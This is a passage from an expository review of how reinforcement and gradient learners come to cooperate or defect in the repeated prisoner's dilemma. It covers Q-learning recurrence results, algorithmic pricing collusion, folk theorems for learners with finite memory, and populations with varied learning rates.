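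The paper gives a theorem about which profiles keep recurring, a conjecture about the share of time spent in each, and a rule of thumb for when cooperation dominates, which it tests in simulations.

The theorem applies to any profile in which each player's strategy is the best reply to some strategy, not necessarily the partner's. If the step size is small enough, the learners return to every such profile infinitely often, whatever their initial estimates. These profiles always include the one where both players always defect, and they include the one where both play Pavlov whenever that is an equilibrium.

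The proof relies on exploration, which can produce any finite sequence of actions. So there is always a small chance that the players will act for the next K rounds as if they were following some other pair of strategies. Each player then seems to face a fixed partner and, by known error bounds for Q-learning, has a positive chance of learning the best reply. This chance may be tiny, but it is the same in each block of K rounds, so in an infinite game such learning happens infinitely often.

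This rules out both permanent cooperation and permanent defection, but the theorem doesn't establish how often cooperation and defection occur. It also doesn't cover the step sizes in the paper's simulations. For every discount factor they use, the proof's formula requires a step size below 0.0004, and usually far below it. The main simulations use step sizes from 0.1 to 0.2, and no simulation in the paper uses one below 0.01.

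Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that, for small enough step sizes, the share of time spent in each profile approaches a fixed number that does not depend on the initial estimates. Recurrence alone doesn't imply this. The standard proof would require randomness to smooth out small differences between starting points, and they don't know whether the learning process meets this condition.

To predict when cooperation dominates, they compare how easily fluctuations can dislodge the learners from Pavlov and from always defecting. Learners leave an equilibrium when fluctuations reverse the order of their two value estimates in some state. This is most likely in the state where the two values are closest, so they use the smallest gap to measure stability.

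Without exploration, the gaps are easy to calculate. When both players always defect, cooperating for one round costs P − S in every state. When both play Pavlov, the smallest gap occurs after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and it equals γ(R − P) − (T − R), the punishment for defecting minus the gain. Pavlov has the larger minimum gap when

γ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

This condition is stricter than the one for Pavlov to be an equilibrium, and exploration makes it even stricter. The last column below uses Meylahn and Schäfer's full formula with ε = 0.1. A player who explores chooses each action with equal probability.

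| T, R, P, S | Pavlov is an equilibrium | Pavlov is more stable, ε near 0 | Pavlov is more stable, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | never | never | never |
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | γ above 0.33 | γ above 0.67 | γ above 0.85 |
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | γ above 0.13 | γ above 0.25 | γ above 0.31 |

The payoff for being exploited, S, appears in this boundary but not in the equilibrium conditions for Pavlov and grim trigger. A lower S makes mutual defection harder to leave because a player who cooperates with a defector earns less. The bottom row contains the payoffs from Bertrand and colleagues' example, where γ = 0.6 is well above the boundary.

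The comparison is a heuristic. It doesn't account for differences in the size of the fluctuations, which depend on the rewards as well as on exploration. It also leaves out grim trigger, whose players mostly defect once exploration has set off the punishment.

### How well the boundary predicts cooperation

Meylahn and Schäfer first checked which settings give stable shares of time within 200 million rounds. They started each simulation from ten different sets of estimates and required the resulting shares to agree within five percentage points. Step sizes and exploration rates of at least 0.1 usually met this test. At lower values, the learners often stayed near their starting point for too long.

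They then tested 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, step sizes and exploration rates, with ten starting points for each. They evaluated the boundary's predictions with macro F1, which gives equal weight to the cooperative and the defecting cases. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and shifting it slightly in either direction made the predictions worse.

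These scores depend on a generous definition of cooperation. A setting counts as cooperative if, of the time the learners spend in five common profiles, more than half is in Pavlov, always cooperate or lose-shift. But two lose-shift players defect every other round. Counting actions instead of strategies gives mixed results.

| Outcome to predict | Macro F1 score |
|---|---|
| Both players defect in most rounds | about 0.95 |
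| Both players cooperate in most rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Both cooperate more than half as often as two exploring Pavlov players would | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The boundary is thus a much better predictor of where mutual defection stops dominating than of steady cooperation. This is partly because exploration interrupts cooperation even when neither player's strategy changes. Two players who always use Pavlov both cooperate in about 82% of rounds at ε = 0.1 and 67% at ε = 0.2. Close to the boundary, there is also a substantial share of rounds in which one learner cooperates and the other defects, though over time each learner takes each role equally often.

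The predictions also get worse for slower learners. With a step size and exploration rate of 0.025, the score falls to 0.82. Grim trigger hardly ever appears in the simulations, although it is an equilibrium at many of the tested payoffs.

Earlier simulations point in the same direction. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated independent learners with step sizes and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1. He found a boundary between cooperation and defection that held for both optimistic and pessimistic initial estimates. In Bertrand and colleagues' theorem for learners that don't explore, by contrast, the initial estimates are decisive. Schaefer fitted part of his formula for the boundary to the simulations and gives no theoretical explanation for why it works. He also found correlations above 0.8 between the learners' cooperation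 rates and those of people in laboratory experiments under similar conditions.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simulations in which the step size and discount factor determine whether the learners reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection. In these simulations too, the learners sustain cooperation by playing Pavlov.

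### Learners without memory

Q-learners can cooperate even if they don't remember previous rounds, but for a different reason. They keep only one estimate for each action, so they cannot choose an action based on what their partner just did, as tit-for-tat and Pavlov require.

Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out which states such learners spend their time in as exploration becomes rare. In his model, each estimate moves only towards the payoff just received, so the discount factor has no effect. Two states matter. In one, both players defect and value defecting at P and cooperating at S. In the other, both cooperate and value cooperating at R and defecting at P.

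With ε-greedy exploration, the learners' share of time in mutual defection always approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. To leave mutual defection, both players must try cooperating in the same round, which has a probability of order ε², because a lone cooperator gets S and so has no reason to cooperate again. Mutual cooperation can end with only one player at a time trying defection, which has a probability of order ε. When ε is small, the learners therefore leave cooperation far more readily than they return to it.

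The result can change if learners try an action less often the worse it looks. Under the logit rule, the probability of choosing the lower-valued action shrinks exponentially with the gap between the two estimates. Leaving mutual cooperation then requires choosing defection when its estimate is lower by R − P. Leaving mutual defection requires both players to choose cooperation when its estimate is lower by P − S, and to do so repeatedly if small learning steps raise that estimate too slowly.

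If one joint experiment is enough to raise the estimated value of cooperating above that of defecting, cooperation prevails when 2(P − S) < R − P. At the payoffs used here both sides equal 2, so neither outcome prevails when the step size is at least 1/3, and defection prevails when it is smaller. Raising R to 4 makes cooperation prevail for step sizes above about 0.13. Whatever the payoffs, cooperation fails if even one learner's step size is small enough.

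This condition doesn't include the temptation payoff T, which is central to every condition based on punishment. Dolgopolov's learners cooperate because they estimate the value of defecting from rounds in which both defected, and they rarely test that estimate against a cooperating partner. Their cooperation doesn't depend on expecting a defection to reduce their later payoffs.

Marco Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms and Collusion via Coupling*, study learners without memory in a smoothed version of Q-learning that replaces random updates with their averages. According to Bertrand and colleagues' summary of the results, constant defection is always an equilibrium, and at equilibrium the estimated value of cooperating is never higher than that of defecting. Some payoffs and exploration rates also allow an equilibrium where the two estimates are equal and the players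 cooperate part of the time.

The distinction matters for judging pricing programs. If two sellers keep prices high because each would respond to a price cut, neither gains by undercutting the other. But if prices stay high only because the programs' estimates of what a price cut would earn are wrong, a seller with a better program could profit by cutting its price.

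## A folk theorem for learning agents

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used simulations to test whether pricing programs keep prices high through retaliation or through mistaken estimates. Two sellers' Q-learning programs set prices each round, choosing from 15 prices between just below the competitive level and just above the monopoly level. Each program remembered both prices from the previous round, which gave it 225 states and 3,375 estimates to learn. The programs used γ = 0.95, started with random prices and explored less over time.

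Profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the step size and the exploration schedule. Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the time, the cut lowered the discounted profits of the program that made it. Programs without a memory can't retaliate, and they priced almost competitively. Short-sighted programs did too, with a profit gain of only 16% at γ = 0.35. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) reports a rerun with the same algorithm, in which an index of excess profit rose from 0.20 at γ = 0.1 to 0.65 at γ = 0.95.

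The programs came close to an equilibrium but didn't quite reach one. In about half of the sessions at one typical setting, both programs played a best reply in the states that came up in play, but they almost never did so across all 225 states.

Calvano and colleagues thought analytical results about such learners were out of reach at the time. *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2024) proved that learners can sustain almost any outcome the folk theorem permits, including collusive ones. The March 2026 revision added Clemens Possnig as a fourth author and changed the title to *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*.

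### Cooperation with a finite memory

The usual proofs of the folk theorem let players remember the whole game, which a learner with a finite table can't do. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, showed that a long enough finite memory is sufficient. For any margin of error, there is a memory length M and a threshold for γ below 1 above which players who remember M rounds have a subgame-perfect equilibrium within that margin of any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minmax payoff. The same M works for every target and every γ above the threshold. The equilibrium only approximates the target payoffs because players with a finite memory eventually repeat a cycle. With three or more players, the theorem again requires payoffs that can vary independently enough.

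Giving players a long memory is not enough, as Barlo and colleagues show with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players take turns exploiting each other, and the penalty for any departure is permanent defection. Both remember M rounds, and somebody departed from the pattern exactly M rounds ago. Both should now defect, but the player who would have been due to cooperate under the pattern can cooperate anyway. That player gets 0 instead of 1, and the old offence drops out of memory, leaving only correct alternation in the record. The pattern resumes and the player gets 5 in the next round, which makes the move worthwhile whenever γ exceeds 1/4. The players could agree to forgive at that point, but then the same problem arises one round earlier, and repeating the repair eventually removes the penalty altogether.

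The players solve this by performing a recognisable signal at regular intervals. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cycle of play opens with at least two rounds of mutual cooperation followed by at least one of mutual defection. If a player's memory contains the two cooperative rounds and correct play since, the player continues the cycle. Otherwise both players defect until they remember only mutual defection, and then begin a new cycle. Neither player can fake the signal alone during a punishment, because mutual cooperation requires both players. A player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1 and prolongs the punishment.

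The signal reduces average payoffs only slightly if the cycle is long. With 99 rounds of mutual cooperation and one of mutual defection, each player averages 2.98. The memory it requires is a greater burden, since a Q-learner that remembers just ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma needs about 2.1 million estimates. Barlo and colleagues had shown earlier that one round of memory can be enough when players have a rich set of actions, because small variations in the latest action can encode all earlier play. Calvano and colleagues mention this as a reason why a one-round memory may not greatly restrict sellers with many prices.

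### Why the equilibria must be strict and pure

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues need equilibria that are strict after every history, so that small errors in a learner's estimates can't change its choice of action. The strategies must also be pure, meaning they don't randomise. A Q-learner takes the action with the highest estimate, so it randomises only when it explores. Strictness also rules out mixing, because a player who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them. Punishments must therefore be predictable, which can make them weaker. They can push a player's payoff no lower than the pure minmax payoff, the lowest the others can impose on a player who knows which actions they will take.

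The restriction makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because the worst punishment is to defect. It matters in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins 1 from the other if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. A player who can predict the other's choice always wins 1, while one facing an unpredictable opponent averages 0. Both players' pure minmax payoffs are therefore 1. Their payoffs always sum to zero, so no outcome gives both of them more than 1, and the theorem for learners covers no outcome of this game. *Bounded memory Folk Theorem*, the published version of the finite-memory result, covers payoffs down to the lower, mixed minmax payoff if players can randomise in each round.

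### The theorem for Q-learners

Take a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies with finite memory. Let Q* be the table of each action's true long-run value in each state when everyone plays this equilibrium. A learner's greedy policy is to take the action with the highest current estimated value in each state.

For any failure probability η > 0, there are a distance ρ and a maximum step size such that, if every learner's initial estimates lie within ρ of Q* and the step size α is below the maximum, then with probability at least 1 − η all the greedy policies match the equilibrium in every round of an infinite game.

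Grim trigger at γ = 0.6 shows how the proof works. The table gives the true values when both players use grim trigger and when both always defect. The last two columns give a learner's initial estimates if it values each action as though its partner will always choose at random. Calvano and colleagues set their programs' initial estimates this way.

| Previous round | Grim trigger: cooperate | Grim trigger: defect | Always defect: cooperate | Always defect: defect | Random partner: cooperate | Random partner: defect |
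|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Anything else | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 |

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues set ρ to a quarter of the smallest gap between the best action and any other. For grim trigger that gap is 1, so ρ is 0.25. Errors no larger than ρ can shrink the gap by at most half, so the best action still ranks first.

If nobody explores, each learner's partner responds exactly as Q* assumes as long as all the greedy policies match the equilibrium. The target of an update is the correct reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. That estimate is wrong by at most ρ, so the target is wrong by at most γρ. An update moves the old estimate part of the way towards this target, so no error can grow beyond ρ, and the policies never change.

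Only exploration can disrupt this. Suppose a learner cooperates after a round of mutual cooperation and its grim-trigger partner defects to explore. The learner gets 0 and moves to a state worth 2.5, so its target is 1.5 instead of 7.5. With a step size of 0.1, this one experience moves the estimate by 0.6, well over the permitted 0.25. With a step size of 0.01, it moves the estimate by only 0.06, so exceeding the limit would take several misleading experiences without enough ordinary ones in between to correct the estimate. In the proof, exploration also declines in proportion to α/t in round t, so misleading experiences rarely come close together. With small enough steps, the probability that they ever change a policy is below η.

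Fading exploration is what allows a guarantee for the whole infinite game, since learners that explore at a constant rate never settle permanently.

### Gradient learners and episodes

A second theorem covers a family of gradient methods called q-replicator dynamics. (The q here is just a number and has nothing to do with Q-learning.) Suppose a learner has two actions and cooperates with probability x in some state, and let A be the rate at which its payoff rises with x. The learner then changes x at the rate

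A · xᑫ(1 − x)ᑫ / (xᑫ + (1 − x)ᑫ).

The value of q determines how quickly the learner revives an action that it has almost abandoned.

| q | Method | Rate of change at x = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | projected gradient, the plain policy-gradient step | 0.5A |
| 1 | replicator | 0.0099A |
| 2 | log-barrier | 0.0001A |

For all these methods, learners that start close enough to a strict equilibrium and take suitably small steps converge to it with probability at least 1 − η. "Close" now refers to policies instead of value estimates, so each learner must initially choose the equilibrium action with high probability in every state. Because the equilibrium is strict, its action remains the best in each state even if the partner's policy deviates slightly from equilibrium. The gradient therefore points towards the equilibrium from every nearby policy, and small steps average out the noise in the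 learners' gradient estimates.

The proof builds on *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022), which studied ordinary policy gradient in games with a changing state. The paper showed that learners starting near policies that satisfy a stability condition converge to them with high probability. When the equilibrium policies are deterministic, the learners reach them after finitely many updates.

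The two theorems also describe different ways of playing. The Q-learners play one endless game and update after every round, while the gradient learners play a series of repeated games, called episodes, and update between them. If γ is the probability that an episode continues after each round, a gradient learner can estimate its discounted payoff from the total rewards of finished episodes.

### When players see only signals

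Sellers often can't observe each other's prices and have to infer them from their own sales. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues also consider this kind of imperfect monitoring, where players see signals that depend on everyone's actions. The state is then a record of recent signals. In a strict equilibrium, the best action is still strictly better than the others in every state, so learners that start near the equilibrium have a margin for error. But the signals are random, so they add noise to the learners' estimates even when nobody explores.

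Guaranteeing that suitable equilibria exist is harder, and a learner can't sustain cooperation without one. Barlo and colleagues describe one positive and one negative result. Hörner and Olszewski (2009) proved a folk theorem for finite memory and imperfect monitoring, but it requires a rich set of signals, and the memory needed depends on the discount factor. Cole and Kocherlakota (2005) studied a prisoner's dilemma with noisy public signals. For some parameters, permanent defection is the only finite-memory equilibrium in which both players always use the same strategy, however patient they are. Players with unlimited memory have other equilibria.

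### Which strategies qualify in the prisoner's dilemma

With a one-round memory, the three resting points from the previous section qualify: always defecting at every γ, grim trigger when γ is high enough, and Pavlov when γ is high enough and the payoffs suit it. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues give an example of Pavlov with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, where it is strict for γ above 1/2. Tit-for-tat never qualifies, because it isn't strict at any γ.

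The next table uses the payoffs from the Pavlov example, with γ = 0.6.

| Strategy, used by both players | Smallest gap between actions | Permitted error in the initial estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2 | 0.5 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pavlov | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Pavlov punishes defection only mildly, which leaves little room for error. Its gap grows with patience, reaching 0.8 at γ = 0.9. Pavlov fails at the usual payoffs, but patient learners with a two-round memory can sustain All-or-None there.

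Learners can keep playing grim trigger and still stop cooperating. Suppose two Q-learners start at grim trigger's exact Q-values with α = 0.01, explore with probability α/t in round t, and choose either action with equal probability when exploring. The chance that at least one of them defects by accident in the first million rounds is about 13%, and over an infinite game it is certain to happen. From then on, both defect. They can return to cooperation only if both happen to try it in the same round, and the expected number of such rounds in the infinite game is about 0.00004. Both learners would still be playing grim trigger, as the theorem guarantees, but they would earn 1 per round instead of 3.

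Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger in their experiments and give the same reason. Their programs instead learned to restart cooperation, which Pavlov players and the players in Barlo and colleagues' cycle also do. The problem is smaller for gradient learners, because an accidental defection spoils only the rest of one episode if the next one starts with cooperation.

### Which equilibrium the learners reach

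The theorem for learners preserves nearly all of the folk theorem's huge range of outcomes. Patient learners with a long enough memory could sustain mutual cooperation, a cycle in which one exploits the other, or permanent defection, each as stable as the others. Knowing the payoffs and the learning rule isn't enough to predict which will happen.

The starting condition is also demanding. Estimates that are off by no more than a quarter of the smallest gap already rank every action correctly, so the learners play the equilibrium strategies from the first round. The theorem shows that they will keep playing these strategies as they learn, but not how they came to have such accurate estimates. Starting values based on a random partner are much too inaccurate. In the grim-trigger example, they put the value of continuing mutual cooperation at 3.75 instead of 7.5, an error fifteen times as large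 as the proof allows. They are also unsuitable for always defecting, where one estimate is off by 5.

The result is still relevant to regulators. A seller can train a pricing program in simulation before releasing it, and if the program enters the market with a collusive strategy and meets a program with a matching one, further learning will not necessarily erode the collusion. Calvano and colleagues' programs also learned collusive strategies from a starting point that the theorem doesn't cover. With settings in the middle of the tested range, this took about 850,000 rounds on average, or more than a year and a half at one price change per minute.

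Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave open the size of each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learners reach it. The quarter-gap radius is enough for the proof, but the true basin may be much larger. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on the basins of grim trigger and always defecting for a different algorithm. In this algorithm, each learner keeps its policy fixed for a batch of rounds, estimates each action's value against its partner's current policy, and then moves the values that guide its play part of the way towards the new estimates.

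When that fraction is small, the relative sizes of the gaps between actions determine the bounds on the two basins. Learners that adjust more gradually are more likely to reach whichever equilibrium the gaps favour, so slower adjustment can promote either cooperation or defection. The pattern also held at intermediate fractions in simulations. Martucci and colleagues also prove that their learners reach some equilibrium from any starting point if the game is weakly acyclic and the batches are long enough. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any pair of strategies, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads to an equilibrium.

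Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, studies programs that repeatedly choose how much to produce, and shows that the policies they learn in the long run are the stable points of a differential equation. He gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the programs not to learn the competitive outcome, which is the one-shot equilibrium. These conditions concern the information on which the programs base their actions, so what a seller lets its program observe can affect whether the programs learn to compete.

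A learning rule can also be designed to favour some equilibria over others. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study players who hold explicit beliefs about each other's policies. Each player follows a slightly randomised best reply to its beliefs for a long stretch of play, then tests those beliefs against what it saw. It draws new beliefs at random if the old ones fail the test, and sometimes even if they pass, though this is less likely the higher the payoff it expects.

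The worst-off player is therefore the most likely to upset the current arrangement. If all players link exploration to payoff in the same way, then as exploration and testing errors become rare, they spend almost all of their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, no outcome gives the worse-off player more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so this rule favours cooperation wherever the players can sustain it. For firms choosing quantities, Wang and Wu prove that under suitable conditions on patience, memory and monitoring, every outcome that survives in this limit gives each firm more than the competitive profit. If the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

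The result depends on players knowing the payoffs and computing best replies, and a Q-learner does neither. It also depends on a link between exploration and payoff, which is missing in Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' theorem. Their Q-learners explore on a fixed schedule regardless of their payoffs, so a player with a poor deal is no more likely to disturb it than a player with a good one.

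## Populations of gradient learners

Gradient learners that start close enough to a strict equilibrium stay there, but learners with no prior knowledge rarely start that close. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of policy-gradient learners that remembered one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the pairs failed to learn strategies that maintain cooperation. They failed even though games lasted 20 rounds on average, each game began as if both players had just cooperated, and the learners could have adopted tit-for-tat, grim trigger or Pavlov. When Lerer and Peysakhovich varied the payoffs, cooperation emerged reliably only when it was also the better action in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

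Learners that are just as selfish can do much better in a large population. A simple version of the prisoner's dilemma helps explain both results.

### What pushes a learner towards cooperation

In the donation game, a player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c whatever the partner does, whereas with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 the reduction depends on the partner's move.

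A reactive strategy responds only to the partner's last action. The player cooperates with probability p if the partner cooperated and with probability q, called forgiveness, if the partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures reciprocity. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, so its reciprocity is 1, while always cooperating or always defecting has a reciprocity of 0. *The evolution of stochastic strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1990) studies how such strategies evolve.

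Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out when a gradient learner becomes more cooperative. Let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run shares of rounds in which the learner and its partner cooperate. The partner cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and with r₂ more than that after cooperation, so

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

Without discounting, the learner's average payoff is

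bx₂ − cx₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Each extra unit of cooperation costs the learner c and brings back br₂. Raising either p₁ or q₁ makes the learner cooperate more often, and the payoff changes at these rates:

- for p₁: (br₂ − c) · x₂/(1 − r₁r₂)
- for q₁: (br₂ − c) · (1 − x₂)/(1 − r₁r₂)

The sign of both depends only on br₂ − c. The gradient points towards more cooperation if the partner's reciprocity is above c/b, and towards less if it is below. An unconditional cooperator therefore pushes a learner towards defection just as an unconditional defector does. A partner whose reciprocity is exactly c/b gives the learner the same payoff whatever it does.

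In the next table, b = 1 and c = 1/2, so the threshold is 1/2. The learner starts with p = q = 1/2 and multiplies the gradient by a learning rate of 0.2 in each update.

| Partner's p and q | Partner's reciprocity | Gradient for p and for q | Learner's next p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.15 each | 0.53 each |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.15 each | 0.47 each |

Both partners cooperate in half of all rounds, and the learner initially earns 0.25 against each. It then raises its payoff to 0.259 against both, by cooperating more with one and less with the other.

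### Why defection attracts more starting points

If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, reciprocity exceeds c/b with probability (1 − c/b)²/2. This probability is 12.5% at c/b = 1/2 and only about 40% even at c/b = 0.1. Most random partners therefore push a learner towards defection.

Wolfe and Plotkin prove that for two learners with the same strategy and learning rate, neither p nor q ever rises if their reciprocity starts below c/b and their steps are small enough. At c/b = 1/2, about seven-eighths of the possible starting points for such a pair lead to no more cooperation than the pair began with.

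The balance between cooperation and defection changes when the cost of cooperation, c, is small relative to its benefit, b. In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) adjusted all four memory-one probabilities along the payoff gradient of a player facing copies of itself. At c/b = 0.1, 28% of 6,561 starting points led to full cooperation and 21% to full defection. The rest stopped elsewhere, partly because they ended each run when any probability reached 0 or 1.

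At c/b = 1/2, cooperation is again rare. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 pairs of memory-one players with random initial strategies. Each player tried small random changes to its strategy and kept those that raised its own payoff, rather than computing gradients. About 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and pairs that started out always defecting never stopped defecting.

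Most pairs cooperated when one selfish learner was replaced by a learner that tried to raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs were close and to reduce the gap when they were not. This learner accepted small losses from cooperating occasionally, and by cooperating conditionally it could make cooperation profitable for its selfish partner. A designer who expects to face a selfish learner can therefore gain by deploying a less selfish one.

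### A population of fast and slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin keep every learner selfish and vary only how fast each one learns. They simulate 2,500 agents that start with random reactive strategies, at b = 1 and c = 1/2. In each step, every agent plays an infinitely long game against every agent, including itself, and then adjusts its strategy along the gradient of its own average payoff. Both cooperation probabilities stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small rate of mistakes.

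A population in which every agent has a learning rate of 0.2 ends up always defecting, with payoffs near 0. When the rates are instead spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, which keeps the average at 0.2, the population reaches generous tit-for-tat, with payoffs near the maximum of 0.5.

Both populations become less forgiving at first. Against the initial mix of strategies, the gradients for p and q are both −0.157 or lower for every possible strategy. In the first step, an agent with a learning rate of 0.39 therefore lowers each probability by at least 0.06, unless that probability reaches the lower limit. An agent with a rate of 0.01 may lower each by as little as 0.0016.

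This difference matters because the direction of the gradient soon changes. A player uses p only after its partner has cooperated, so p has little effect on its payoff once most partners defect. In a population that always defects, forgiveness (q) falls 999 times as fast as p. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.01 still has p = 0.95 and q = 0.5 when the others have become defectors. Its q falls to 0 in 100 steps, while its p falls by only about 0.0005. Fast learners lost much of their p earlier, when there was still enough cooperation for p to affect their payoffs.

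Eventually every agent has the minimum forgiveness of 0.001, so its reciprocity is almost equal to its p. At this stage, the population with equal learning rates has the higher average p, but the one with varied rates has the higher maximum. The few highly reciprocal agents matter more than the average because they have a large effect on each other. The push from a partner with a reciprocity of 0.9 outweighs the push from 1.5 defectors if the agent always defects, and from 42 defectors if the agent's own reciprocity is 0.9. A small group of reciprocators can therefore sustain one another in a population of mostly defectors, and as its members move towards tit-for-tat, they push the others more strongly in the same direction.

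Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. When they switched the population that had learned at varied rates to a single, sufficiently low rate, it still reached generous tit-for-tat. When they gave the agents in the other population varied rates, it still ended in defection. Variation therefore led to generous tit-for-tat by preserving high values of p during the collapse.

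### Conditions for each outcome

Wolfe and Plotkin prove a sufficient condition for each outcome in a population where every agent has the minimum forgiveness. The conditions hold for any mixture of learning rates and any step size. Let s be an agent's reciprocity.

- **Tit-for-tat.** If the average of (bs − c)(1 + s) over the population is positive, every agent reaches tit-for-tat in finitely many steps, provided that forgiveness stays at its minimum.
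- **Always defect.** Multiply the terms for agents with s above c/b by 1/(1 − 0.998s)². If the average is still negative, every agent ends up always defecting after finitely many steps.

Apart from a constant, (bs − c)(1 + s) is the push that a partner with reciprocity s gives to an agent that always defects. This agent is the hardest to move towards cooperation, so if the average push on it is positive, the average push on every other agent is positive too. All the agents then become more reciprocal, which raises the average further. The proof for defection works in the opposite direction. The extra weight is the most weight a reciprocal partner can have for any agent, so if the average is negative even with this weight, every agent's p falls and the average keeps falling.

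In a mixture of defectors and tit-for-tat players with c/b = 1/2, the first condition requires just over a third to play tit-for-tat. The second condition holds whenever nobody's reciprocity exceeds 1/2. It can also hold when some agents exceed 1/2, for example if 35% always defect and the others' values of p are spread evenly up to about 0.72. Many populations meet neither condition. A single tit-for-tat player among 2,500 agents rules out the second, because its term is multiplied by about 62,600.

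The first condition's proviso about forgiveness seriously limits the theorem. At some point before all the agents reach tit-for-tat, they all have a reciprocity above c/b, and from then on greater forgiveness raises their payoffs. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that agents free to adjust both probabilities will reach tit-for-tat or generous tit-for-tat.

Neither simulated population met the condition for defection or the one for tit-for-tat when its forgiveness first reached the minimum. The population with equal learning rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900, so from then on it was certain to end in defection. The population with varied learning rates began to forgive again before it met the condition for tit-for-tat. The evidence that varied learning rates lead to cooperation therefore comes from simulations, including a numerical version of the model with infinitely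 many agents.

### Generous tit-for-tat and recovery

In the simulation, agents near tit-for-tat became more forgiving while others were still always defecting. By step 5,800, every agent had p = 0.999, and forgiveness averaged 0.41. As long as partners' reciprocity exceeds c/b, a learner gains by cooperating more, and once p reaches its limit, the only way to cooperate more is to forgive more. If partners forgive too much, their reciprocity falls below c/b and a learner gains by exploiting them.

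These pressures balance when q is close to 1 − c/b. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that when everyone has p = 0.999, the agents' gradients for forgiveness are all zero only if everyone has q = 0.499. Each agent then earns 0.499, compared with 0.4995 if everyone cooperated as often as the limits allow.

The simulated population approached this point slowly. After 25,000 steps, one agent was still exploiting the others' forgiveness, with p at about 0.68. Wolfe and Plotkin continued with a sample of 125 agents, multiplied the agents' learning rates by 100 and ran ten billion more updates. The sample moved very close to generous tit-for-tat but didn't reach it.

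This equilibrium isn't strict, because all replies to a partner playing generous tit-for-tat are equally good. The theorem about gradient learners near strict equilibria therefore doesn't apply, and small disturbances can upset cooperation. If every agent becomes slightly more forgiving, everyone's reciprocity falls below c/b. Agents with equal learning rates then all move the same way, and the proof about identical learners shows that they can never return. In simulations, adding one millionth to everyone's forgiveness sent such a population to permanent defection.

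A population with varied learning rates recovered from the same disturbance, again because slow learners kept a high p. Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed random fractions of 250 agents by different amounts, 500 times each for populations with varied and equal rates. Every agent returned to p = 0.999 each time when rates varied, but no agent ever did when they were equal. The proof covers only a disturbance that moves all the agents to the same strategy, so these results come from simulation alone.

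Further simulations varied the payoffs, the spread of learning rates and the population size. A higher b/c made cooperation more common, and a wider spread of rates allowed cooperation at a lower b/c. Populations of 1,000 almost always reached the same outcome under the same conditions, while populations of ten often didn't.

### Brief encounters with random partners

In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) found that populations can also learn to cooperate when everyone has the same learning rate. They simulated 1,000 players with memory-one strategies, using T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and γ = 0.9999. After each repeated game, both players took one small step along the gradient of their own payoff.

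When players kept the same partner throughout, the average payoff ended slightly above 1 because only a few pairs learned to cooperate. When they got a new random partner after every step, the average payoff fell at first and then rose to 3. A separate calculation for infinitely many players with reactive strategies gave a similar result. The number of steps each player needed stayed bounded as the population grew.

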